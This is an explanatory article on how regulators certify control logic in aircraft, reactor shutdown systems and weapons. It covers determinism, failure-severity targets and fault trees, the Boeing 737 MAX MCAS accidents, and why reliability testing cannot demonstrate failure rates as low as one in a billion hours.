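# Certifying deterministic control logic for aircraft, nuclear plants and autonomous weapons

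## What is being certified, and what the words mean

In safety engineering, certification is an authority's formal finding that the evidence about a system meets the rules for a stated use. Aviation agencies, nuclear regulators and military safety boards make such findings about automated equipment whose failure can kill many people, such as autopilots, reactor shutdown systems and the devices that keep a bomb from arming while it is still attached to the aircraft. For decades, the control logic in this equipment consisted of formulas and rules that engineers wrote down, and approval methods were designed for logic of that kind. Manufacturers now also want to use neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and armed forces want weapons that select their own targets. It is mostly wrong to call the older logic "deterministic" and the newer kind not, though people often do,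 and a certifier who believes this distinction will look for problems in the wrong place.

### Formulas, rules and modes

In a handbook for pilots, the US Federal Aviation Administration, or FAA, describes an autopilot as a set of servo actuators, which move the aircraft's controls, together with the circuits that make them move by the right amount for the task. One such task is holding an altitude. Suppose that a pilot cruising at 10,000 feet switches altitude hold on. The equipment stores 10,000 feet as its target. A downdraught then carries the aircraft to 9,950 feet. Many times a second the controller measures the altitude, subtracts it from the target, and multiplies the difference by a fixed number, the gain, to get a correction to the aircraft's pitch:

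pitch correction = K × (target altitude − measured altitude)

With a gain K of 0.02 degrees per foot (an invented figure), the error of 50 feet produces a command of one degree nose-up. As the aircraft climbs, the error and the command both shrink. This cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting is a feedback loop, and the formula inside it is a control law. Real control laws have more terms than this one. A lecture on altitude controllers from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) shows that the gain has to stay very small, because a larger gain makes the loop unstable and the aircraft swings above and below its target by growing amounts. Even the lecture's worked example has a predicted overshoot of 30 per cent and takes 28 seconds to settle.

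A reactor shutdown system works by a rule. In a pressurised-water reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the core, and a tank called the pressurizer regulates that pressure. According to training material from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when the pressure rises, the ordinary control system sprays relatively cool water into the steam at the top of the tank, which condenses some of the steam and lowers the pressure. If the spray is not enough, two relief valves open. So far this is control in the autopilot's sense, with equipment working to bring a measured value back to where it should be.

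A separate reactor protection system handles disturbances that the control system cannot correct. According to the NRC (2008), its purpose is to keep the plant within its safety limits, including the limit on coolant pressure. Four sensors measure this pressure, and a comparator on each one trips when the reading rises above a fixed threshold. If at least two of the four have tripped, the system opens the breakers that supply the control-rod mechanisms, and the rods drop into the core. Because a shutdown requires two trips out of four, one broken sensor can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. The logic has a yes-or-no output and no gain to tune.

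An autopilot has many control laws, such as those for holding an altitude, following a heading or climbing at a set rate, and its mode logic selects among them. *Flight Guidance System Requirements Specification* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2003) sets out the full mode logic for a typical regional jet, written for NASA as a realistic example and not as a product. One of its modes, altitude select, levels the aircraft off at an altitude the crew has dialled in. While the mode is armed, its control law issues no commands, but the equipment monitors how fast the aircraft is closing on the target and works out the best point to begin levelling off. At that point the mode enters capture, which flies a smooth transition, and then track, which holds the aircraft at the target altitude. It cannot return from track to capture, and the only exit from track is to deselect the mode. Whenever the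 autopilot is on, exactly one vertical and one lateral mode must be active, since two vertical control laws could command different pitches at once.

Each of these rules is easy to read, but combinations of them cause trouble. A pilot might press the go-around switch to abandon a landing at the same moment the copilot presses a display switch. Miller and colleagues ranked such events so that the more important one overrides the other, then found that some pairs could safely take effect together. They reported that they could have confirmed the final ordering with confidence only with formal analysis tools, which are programs that search every state of a model or prove theorems about it.

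### Determinism

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls a system deterministic if identical inputs produce identical outputs. The definition comes from its concept paper on machine learning, which sets out a first set of objectives for companies that want to use learned components in aviation. For control equipment, the definition must also include internal state. At 9,950 feet, for example, altitude hold will command a climb or a descent depending on its stored target. A control system is therefore deterministic if the same inputs and internal state always produce the same output.

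Testers value this property because a deterministic model has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, which gives them one right answer to compare the machine against, as the computer scientist Edward Lee explains in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015). The machine only approximates the model, and an alpha particle can flip a bit in its memory. Timing is a more persistent difficulty. A program in C, the usual language for such equipment, does not specify how long its steps take, so two processors can both run the same flight-control code correctly and still move the control surfaces at different moments. Whether the program counts as deterministic depends on whether the time at which data arrive is one of the inputs, a question that *Determinism*, a later article, treats in general form. According to Lee, aviation authorities therefore certify the code together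 with the hardware that runs it, and aircraft manufacturers stockpile enough microprocessors for a production run of perhaps 50 years.

A deterministic system can still be unpredictable. EASA defines predictability as the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of a system's state, and says that missing information or excessive complexity may make a forecast fail. The equations of a weather model are deterministic, but a small error in the starting values still makes next month's forecast unreliable.

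It also does not make a system understandable to its users. Engineers at NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins studied mode confusion, in which the crew believes the automation is in one mode when it is in another. They linked it to several accidents involving modern aircraft. Pilots can misread what mode logic is doing even when it follows all its rules.

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same inputs and state, but that output can be wrong. In 2015 the FAA issued a directive for the Boeing 787, published in the Federal Register (2015), without waiting for the usual public comment. Laboratory testing had shown that a software counter in each generator control unit would overflow, or run past the largest number it could hold, after 248 days of continuous power. That figure is consistent with a signed 32-bit counter that ticks a hundred times a second, which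 overflows after about 248.5 days. The unit would then go into a failsafe mode. If all four main units had been powered up at the same time, they would do this together, whatever the phase of flight, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power.

### Random failures and design faults

The 787 counter was a design fault, a mistake in requirements, design or code that is present in every copy. EASA calls this a "development error" and distinguishes it from a failure. An error may cause a failure, but it is in the system from the start. Random hardware failures, such as a worn bearing, a cracked solder joint or a bit flipped by a particle, usually affect only one unit at a time. Engineers can estimate their rate from past records, and a spare unit takes over from the broken one.

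Having four generator control units protected the 787 well against wear and breakage, but not against the software counter's fault if all four had started together. A mechanic could not have repaired the units, because nothing in them had broken. The FAA first ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, which it estimated would take one hour of labour and cost 85 dollars. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) then required new software that fixed the fault.

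The evidence that normally supports a claim of reliability can also fail to reveal a design fault. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, part of the application for two reactors at the South Texas Project, commits the designers of the protection system to proven technology, so that there is enough failure history to support the reliability goals. Such a history is good evidence about sensors and relays, but weak evidence about a design mistake that has no effect until the 249th day.

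### Verification, validation and certification

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation shows that those requirements are right for the real task. For the reactor trip, an engineer verifies the logic by feeding rising pressure signals to the comparators and confirming that the breakers open at the specified limit. To validate the limit, the engineer checks that it is low enough to protect the pipes even though pressure may keep rising briefly after the rods begin to fall. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (2017) lists both among the aims of certification, calling them "implementation correctness" and "specification validity", and adds that people must be able to understand the implementation.

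Much of the danger comes from faulty requirements, which validation is meant to catch. Miller and colleagues cited investigators of safety-critical systems who had found that requirements errors were more likely to affect safety than design or coding errors. They also cited a well-known study in which correcting a requirements error cost ten times as much during unit testing as during requirements analysis, and 100 to 200 times as much once the product was in use. More verification does not help, because a test based on a wrong requirement will pass when the system does the wrong thing.

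In certification, an outside authority makes a finding about a system for a stated use. Testing alone cannot show that a large program contains no mistakes, so authorities ask for development assurance. EASA defines this as planned and systematic work that shows, to an adequate level of confidence, that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The level of confidence required depends on the component's assurance level, a grade that rises with the harm its failure could cause.

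### Where a trained neural network differs

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers. It consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple function and passes the result to the next layer. During training, a learning algorithm runs the network on examples, such as photographs labelled "runway" or "no runway", measures how far the output is from the label, and repeatedly adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error. In what EASA calls offline learning, the developers freeze the weights when training ends. In online learning, the weights keep changing in service, so the network in use next year may differ from the one the authority examined.

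Running a neural network with frozen weights is only arithmetic. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a paper on large language models, accepts that such a network is deterministic in theory, but stresses that a seemingly negligible change to one weight can alter its behaviour considerably. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) sorts the exceptions to determinism into two kinds. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, by design. Even with random sampling switched off, the way a server groups requests and the rounding of numbers can cause small differences. The developers of an airborne network can avoid most of this variation by leaving out random sampling, fixing the order of the arithmetic, and testing on the processor that will fly.

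*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that neural networks fail the same-input, same-output test because they sample randomly. That is a fair description of a chatbot, but the argument does not apply to a frozen network that locates a runway in a camera image, because it does no sampling. The paper makes a stronger argument when it quotes a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, which found that in machine learning "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

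An assessor examining altitude-hold software can trace the line of code that subtracts the measured altitude from the target to the requirement that calls for it. No weight in a runway-detecting neural network corresponds to a requirement in this way. There is a written requirement to detect the runway, but no written description of how a runway appears in the pixels of an image taken in rain at dusk, so the training images serve as the description. *Prophecy* (2025), which presents a tool for extracting formal properties from trained networks, starts from the observation that networks learn only from examples, often with no high-level specification, whereas engineers usually design traditional safety-critical software from requirements.

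A certifier therefore needs to know whether someone built the behaviour from written requirements. Some networks have such requirements. In *Spec2Weights* (2026), a language model writes small networks from a specification, and each network has a certificate that records the inputs on which it is exact. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) treats a set of lookup tables as the formal specification, compares a network with them at every point of a grid of inputs, and stores each deviation. In both cases, the network can be verified against a definite specification. Validation remains as hard as ever, and *Spec2Weights* warns that a network written from a wrong specification, such as an outdated tax schedule, gets its certificate as easily as one written from a correct specification.

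### Who certifies, and on what evidence

The authorities for civil aircraft are the FAA in the United States and EASA in the European Union. *AI aided Document Framework for Certification of Novel Aircraft Propulsion Systems* (2025) explains that the European Commission issues the basic regulations and the annex known as Part 21, while EASA issues the certification specifications. The manufacturer submits plans, a safety assessment, requirements, and test and analysis results to show how the design meets each rule. Rules for learned components are much newer. EASA said its concept paper was not definitive guidance, then proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act.

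American reactors need a licence from the NRC. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* directs staff to review the trip system from the sensors to the devices that carry out the shutdown, including software and firmware. The applicant submits a safety analysis report. The one for South Texas describes four redundant divisions of sensor channels, trip logic and actuators, along with two divisions of manual controls.

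Weapons usually go before boards inside the armed forces, such as the US Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, so the certifier and the customer belong to the same organisation. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) regulates military aircraft and has commissioned research into how well safety cases work for them.

British defence projects, and many others, present their safety evidence in a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (ASEMS Online, 2024) defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A shorter safety case report summarises it. The safety consultancy Adelard divides the case into claims about a property of the system, the evidence, and the argument that links them. For the reactor trip, one claim might be that no single sensor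 failure can prevent a shutdown on high pressure. The evidence would include tests in which engineers disabled each sensor in turn. The engineers would also have to argue that those tests cover the ways a sensor can fail, including sticking at a normal reading. If they had only unplugged the sensors, the case would have a gap, however many tests they ran, because unplugging a sensor does not reproduce a stuck reading.

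The phrase about application and environment also matters in practice. If a manufacturer moves an approved altitude-hold program to a different airframe without changing the code, a gain that was safe on the old aircraft may make the new one oscillate, because the new aircraft responds differently to its controls.

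## Setting the safety target from the consequences of failure

The evidence an aircraft system needs depends on what its failure would do to the aircraft. A failed reading light inconveniences one passenger, while a fault that forces the nose down after take-off can kill everyone aboard. Engineers therefore rank the consequences before they have a detailed design to analyse. For large aeroplanes, the governing rule is 25.1309 in both the American regulations and EASA's certification specifications. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) provides the American guidance on meeting it. Most manufacturers also follow ARP4754B, on developing aircraft and their systems, and ARP4761A, on assessing their safety, both from the standards body SAE.

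### Ranking the failures

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and each of its systems must do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong, with and without the crew noticing. They start from functions because a single piece of equipment may perform several, and because the equipment may not exist yet.

Altitude hold can fail in ways that differ greatly in severity. If it switches off with a warning, the pilot flies by hand, which is a small nuisance. If it drifts slowly off altitude with no warning, the aircraft may come close to other traffic. If it commands a steep dive near the ground, the crew may have no time to recover. Engineers rank the severity of each failure condition separately, taking into account the phase of flight, the weather and anything else likely to lessen or worsen the effect.

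The FAA sorts failure conditions into five ranks by severity. A catastrophic condition would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A hazardous one would greatly reduce safety margins, overload the crew so badly that they became unreliable, or seriously injure or kill a small number of people other than the flight crew. A major condition would significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's work, and might injure passengers. The remaining ranks are minor and no safety effect.

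The rank determines how often the condition may occur. For a major condition the limit is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, or once in 100,000 hours. It is 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous condition and 10⁻⁹, once in a billion hours, for a catastrophic one.

Engineers may rank a failure lower if they can expect the crew to notice and correct it in time. This judgement about human behaviour, made early in the project, can relax the target by a factor of 10,000.

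### Where one in a billion comes from

British regulators did most of this arithmetic in the 1960s, while working out how to certify Concorde. According to the FAA's history of the figure, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. All system faults together should then cause less than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

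10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has never changed the values. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to use the same figure for electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over crowded areas.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, too long for any test programme, so the figure has to come from calculation. The limit is also less strict than it sounds. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 60 million hours in all. A single catastrophic condition exactly at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in the life of that fleet, and a hundred such conditions would be expected to cause six accidents. The FAA wants each condition to be so rare that nobody anticipates it in the life of the type. For catastrophic failures to be that rare across the whole aircraft,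 most conditions must fall well below the limit.

The FAA does not treat the probability values as accident-rate goals. It keeps them because aircraft certified using these values, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, have had an acceptable safety record. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Engineers normally calculate a failure's probability per flight hour by dividing its probability during an average flight by the flight's length. An automatic landing takes only minutes, however, and dividing its risk by the length of a ten-hour flight would make it look ten times safer than it is. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA therefore has applicants calculate the probability per flight and divide by one hour.

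### Dividing the target down a fault tree

A fault tree starts from one failure condition and works down to the component failures that could cause it. If any one of several events would be enough, the engineer joins them with an OR gate and, when their probabilities are small, adds those probabilities. If all of the events must happen, the engineer uses an AND gate and multiplies the probabilities.

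Suppose that a computer adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail that trims the aircraft nose-up or nose-down. If it ran the stabiliser fully nose-down, the pilots could not hold the aircraft. A separate monitor watches for wrong commands and cuts off the motor. Disaster requires the computer to issue a wrong command after the monitor has failed unnoticed. With invented failure rates and a flight of 2.5 hours, the tree looks like this:

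| Event | Failure rate per hour | Exposure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer issues a wrong command | 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 hours (one flight) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Monitor has failed unnoticed | 10⁻⁶ | 100 hours (between tests) | 10⁻⁴ |
| Both (AND gate) | | | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |

This result is for the last flight before the monitor's next test, when a hidden failure is most likely. The design only just meets the target. If mechanics tested the monitor every 1,000 hours, the result would be ten times too high. If the monitor tested itself before every flight, the result would fall to 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹.

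Designers also use the tree in the other direction, placing 10⁻⁹ at the top and working out what each part must achieve. If the computer goes wrong once in 100,000 hours, the monitor can be out of action on at most one flight in 10,000, and that limit becomes a requirement for the monitor's supplier and for the maintenance schedule. Once the parts exist, engineers enter their actual failure rates and check the total. They also work upwards from the parts in a failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each component's failure.

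Failures that can stay hidden for many flights have their own limits. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the final rule that revised 25.1309, acknowledges that the earlier rules did not prevent certification of an aircraft with a hidden failure that needed only one more to cause an accident. Designers must now remove such failures where practical. Where a hidden failure and one other could still cause a catastrophe, the chance that the hidden failure is present must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and the other failure must have a rate of no more than about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The design in one of the FAA's worked examples does not comply because its hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, even though the combined probability of the two failures is only 10⁻⁹ on a 2.5-hour flight.

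Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. The computer and the monitor might both get wet because they sit in the same equipment bay, or they might share a wrong specification. Engineers have to look for such links separately, because a fault tree that assumes independence will not show them.

### No single failure may be catastrophic

Now suppose the computer and the monitor both read the same sensor, which gives a false value once in a million hours. That false value causes the computer to issue a wrong command and the monitor to accept it. The sensor therefore joins the tree through an OR gate, and the total rises to about 10⁻⁶ per hour, a thousand times the target.

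A sensor that fails only once in ten billion hours would bring the total to 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which is close enough to the target because the FAA accepts a factor of three at this level. The design would still be unacceptable, because a separate part of 25.1309 does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophic condition, whatever its probability. Failures that engineers cannot show to be independent also count as a single failure.

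This rule protects against mistakes in the numbers. Engineers can measure a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour from service records, and if they are wrong by a factor of ten, a second independent part still protects against an accident. Nobody has records that could support a claim of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour for one sensor. The FAA allows an exception for a failure that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree would not occur, but applicants may not use probabilities to justify this exception.

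The ban covers only catastrophic conditions. A single failure is allowed to cause a hazardous or major condition if that failure is rare enough.

### Why software gets a level and not a failure rate

The failure rates in a fault tree describe random hardware failures. A design fault, such as the Boeing 787's overflowing counter, has no such rate. How often it causes a failure depends on how often the triggering conditions arise, and an engineer who knew those conditions would correct the fault instead of calculating its frequency.

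The FAA applies its numerical safety targets to what it calls "statistically controllable" hazards and handles design mistakes through development assurance, although simple equipment can be tested exhaustively instead. Assurance levels run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no safety effect. A glossary from the aviation news service The Air Current distinguishes the level of a function from the level of an item, the hardware or software that carries it out. The item's level determines how much checking its developers must do. A complex chip needs both a failure rate, because it can break, and an assurance level, because its designers can make mistakes.

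A system's architecture can lower the development assurance level its functions need. Under ARP4754B, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independently developed functions both fail, engineers may develop both to level B instead of one to level A. This is a judgement about rigour, and nobody has shown that two level B programs are together as reliable as one level A program.

Other industries grade equipment differently. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose a level by how much the safety function must reduce a risk, which depends on the frequency and severity of the danger. Each level has one numerical band for functions that run continuously and another for those that are rarely needed, such as a reactor trip. The bands cover random hardware failures. For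 software, the standard prescribes development techniques that are stricter at higher levels, much as aviation does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sorts nuclear equipment into three safety classes by its role in an accident and the severity of the consequences if it fails. The NRC has traditionally divided equipment more simply into safety-related and the rest, and American weapon programmes use their own scheme, MIL-STD-882E.

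| Scheme | Grade | Basis for the grade | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A | Catastrophic failure | About 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less |
| | B | Hazardous failure | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
| | C | Major failure | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| | D | Minor failure | About 10⁻³ or less; no calculation required |
| | E | No safety effect | None |
| IEC 61508 | SIL 4 | Largest risk reduction | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, or 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ per demand |
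| | SIL 3 | | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ per demand |
| | SIL 2 | | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 10⁻³ to 10⁻² per demand |
| | SIL 1 | Smallest risk reduction | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour, or 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ per demand |
| Nuclear (IAEA) | Class 1 | Brings the plant under control after an accident; severe consequences if it fails | None attached to the class |
| | Class 2 | Backs up class 1, or keeps the plant safe in the longer term | None attached to the class |
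| | Class 3 | Other functions that matter to safety | None attached to the class |

Grades from different schemes are not interchangeable. A SIL 3 certificate does not show that a controller meets level B, even though the numerical targets overlap, because the two schemes require different evidence about the development process.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing rated one failure of the 737 MAX as less severe than it was, which weakened the later steps of the assessment. The aircraft has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explained that in some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall, these engines made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing added a control law, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to restore the feel. In manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down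 whenever the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) rose above a threshold.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) records that Boeing ranked unintended MCAS operation as major in normal flight. Because of that ranking, Boeing did not have to draw a fault tree or carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, which were required only for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, according to an Indonesian investigators' finding reprinted by the aviation news site AirInsight. The ban on single catastrophic failures did not apply either, and a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

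Boeing based the rank on how it expected pilots to respond. It assumed that they would notice the trim wheel turning or the column growing heavy, correct the trim at once, and treat any continuing movement as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a memorised procedure ending with the use of two cutout switches. FAA guidance supported this. In a 2012 flight-test guide, the agency told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to reduce such forces.

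Boeing checked the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate a failed sensor. On the real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading also set off the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by rattling the control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to diagnose several symptoms at once, while the simulator pilots had only one. When Boeing decided in March 2016 to extend MCAS to lower speeds, it repeated the pilot evaluation and kept the same rank.

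On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high from take-off. MCAS had no other source of data, according to a summary of the Indonesian investigators' report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, but releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from its current position, so any movement the pilots did not reverse accumulated. MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and all 189 people on board died.

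Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive as an interim remedy, which again relied on the pilots by requiring them to follow an expanded runaway-stabiliser procedure. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The recorded data indicate that the crew used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the column. About half a minute before impact, electric trim was working again and MCAS activated once more. The crash killed 157 people.

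The NTSB found that none of the three crews reacted as Boeing had assumed, although the expected response was possible. On the flight before the Lion Air accident, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the trim and landed safely. Even that captain turned the trim back on once, and switched it off again when the problem returned. If a crew's delay can cause the loss of the aircraft, the condition is catastrophic. A design in which one sensor can trigger that condition therefore breaks the single-failure rule, however reliable the sensor is.

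How the work was organised may have helped to hide this. The FAA had invited nine foreign authorities to join a panel reviewing the certification. The news report *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* quotes the panel's finding that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

Before the aircraft returned to service in November 2020, Boeing changed the software so that it compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The comparison cannot identify which sensor is wrong, but it does not need to, because losing MCAS is much less serious than having it act wrongly. The FAA confirmed in tests that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour is acceptable without MCAS. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it stops while the pilots can still control the aircraft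 with the column alone.

The FAA also required, more broadly, that after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. When engineers reviewed the whole system against this requirement, they found another failure, an extremely unlikely one inside a flight control computer, that would have needed prompt action by the pilots. Boeing added a monitor that lets the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), an independent advisory board had Boeing document how its aircraft and system hazard assessments fitted together, and asked for the final MCAS fault trees.

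Manufacturers may still count on the crew when they rank a failure's severity. Under the 2024 guidance, they have to verify that the system gives the expected warnings, that pilots will recognise them, and that pilots can be expected to act in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put a probability on pilot error, so once specialists accept that an action is reasonable, manufacturers treat it as done in their analysis. Under the same guidance, applicants are also asked to consider what happens if the crew act late or not at all. An assessor can do this by taking every condition that was ranked lower because of crew action and ranking it again without that action. If a condition then ranks as catastrophic, the assessor should look for any single failure that could cause it.

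## How much reliability testing and operating experience can show

A short calculation shows that it is impractical to demonstrate a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour by running the system and counting failures. Certifiers therefore rely on evidence about the design.

### Running without failure

Suppose that the inputs that trigger a design fault arrive unpredictably but at a constant average rate r per hour, and that what happens in one hour has no bearing on the next. Then

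probability of no failure in t hours = e^(−rt)

To show with 99 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below a limit of r per hour, a test must be long enough that a system exactly at the limit would have only a 1 per cent chance of passing. The chance of such a system running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt), and setting this to 0.01 gives t = ln(100)/r, or about 4.6/r. With r = 10⁻⁹, the test needs 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take about 1,500 years to fly that many hours. Accepting 95 per cent confidence shortens this to 1,000 years.

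A fleet that flew 60 million hours over its lifetime without a failure would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is nearly 80 times the target of 10⁻⁹.

For a reactor shutdown system, the target is a probability of failure per demand, p. The chance that the system handles n demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 99 per cent confidence that p is no higher than 10⁻⁴, testers need about 46,000 demands without a failure. If one demand fails and they carry on, they need about 66,000 in all, with no further failures, because they must also rule out a system that misses the target but happened to fail only once.

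| Claim | No failures, 95% confidence | No failures, 99% confidence | One failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 6.6 billion hours |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 46 million hours | 66 million hours |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours | 660,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands | 66,000 demands |
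| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands | 6,600 demands |

A regulator will not license a shutdown system with a known fault, so the developers have to fix it and test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, showed that repeating the original test from the beginning can be too lenient, because a team that keeps resubmitting its software will eventually pass by luck. Their rule counts every demand so far, including the failures. For a target of 10⁻³, a failure on the 1,000th demand means that the next version must survive 5,635 more, about a thousand more than the original test required. If the failure comes on the last demand of the original test, the next version must survive only 2,033 more. The rule assumes that the repair has not introduced a new fault, which could be worse than the old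 one.

### Attempts to get round the arithmetic

In 1993 two papers examined ways engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took a required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000.

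Reliability growth models extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. One such model, fitted to data from an experimental program, predicted that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will almost never fail together. But if two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundredfold.

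Butler and Finelli did find that testers could measure the reliability of a system that rarely receives inputs in service, because the test depends on the number of inputs rather than the time elapsed. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can feed it ten a second, the million years shrink to 1.3 years. This is why a simulator can put a shutdown system through tens of thousands of demands. A flight controller already reads ten or more inputs a second in service, so testers can't speed up its testing much. Butler and Finelli wrote that engineers of such systems were in "a terrible bind" because they had to relax the requirement or give up measuring whether they had met it.

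Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and the observer would need to see a billion failure-free hours before the chance of a billion more was even.

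Fixing bugs during the test brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause frequent failures appear first. In one command and control program, total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Littlewood and Strigini also cited data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

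If a development method has succeeded on all of n projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure. Combining a good record with failure-free testing increases confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. A mathematical proof also leaves some doubt, because it applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

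DO-178, the aviation industry's software standard, set no numerical requirement for the probability of software errors because, according to its text, nobody could estimate that probability with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that the authorities demanded a very low failure probability and then accepted evidence that could not demonstrate it. They preferred designs that require less reliability from the software. British nuclear guidance of the time, for example, did not let analysts assume a software failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand, a figure that 46,000 tests can support.

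Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected some readers' conclusion that DO-178 was right to ask for no number because nobody could supply one. They also denied ever having set a fixed limit such as 10⁻⁴. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, although the results then depended more on whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the program that checked each answer made mistakes. They also argued that people had misread the evidence from good development practice. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every fault, so they support a probability that the software has none, but not any particular failure rate.

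### Starting from the chance that there are no faults

A program without safety-related faults never has a safety failure. If assessors can justify a 90 per cent chance that a program is free of such faults, it has at least a 90 per cent chance of never having a safety failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, pointed out that this might by itself satisfy the aviation rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the life of an aircraft type. Few people would accept this argument alone, because there would still be a 10 per cent chance of a fault, which might make the software fail on one flight in a hundred. Operating experience can readily rule out faults that cause failures that often.

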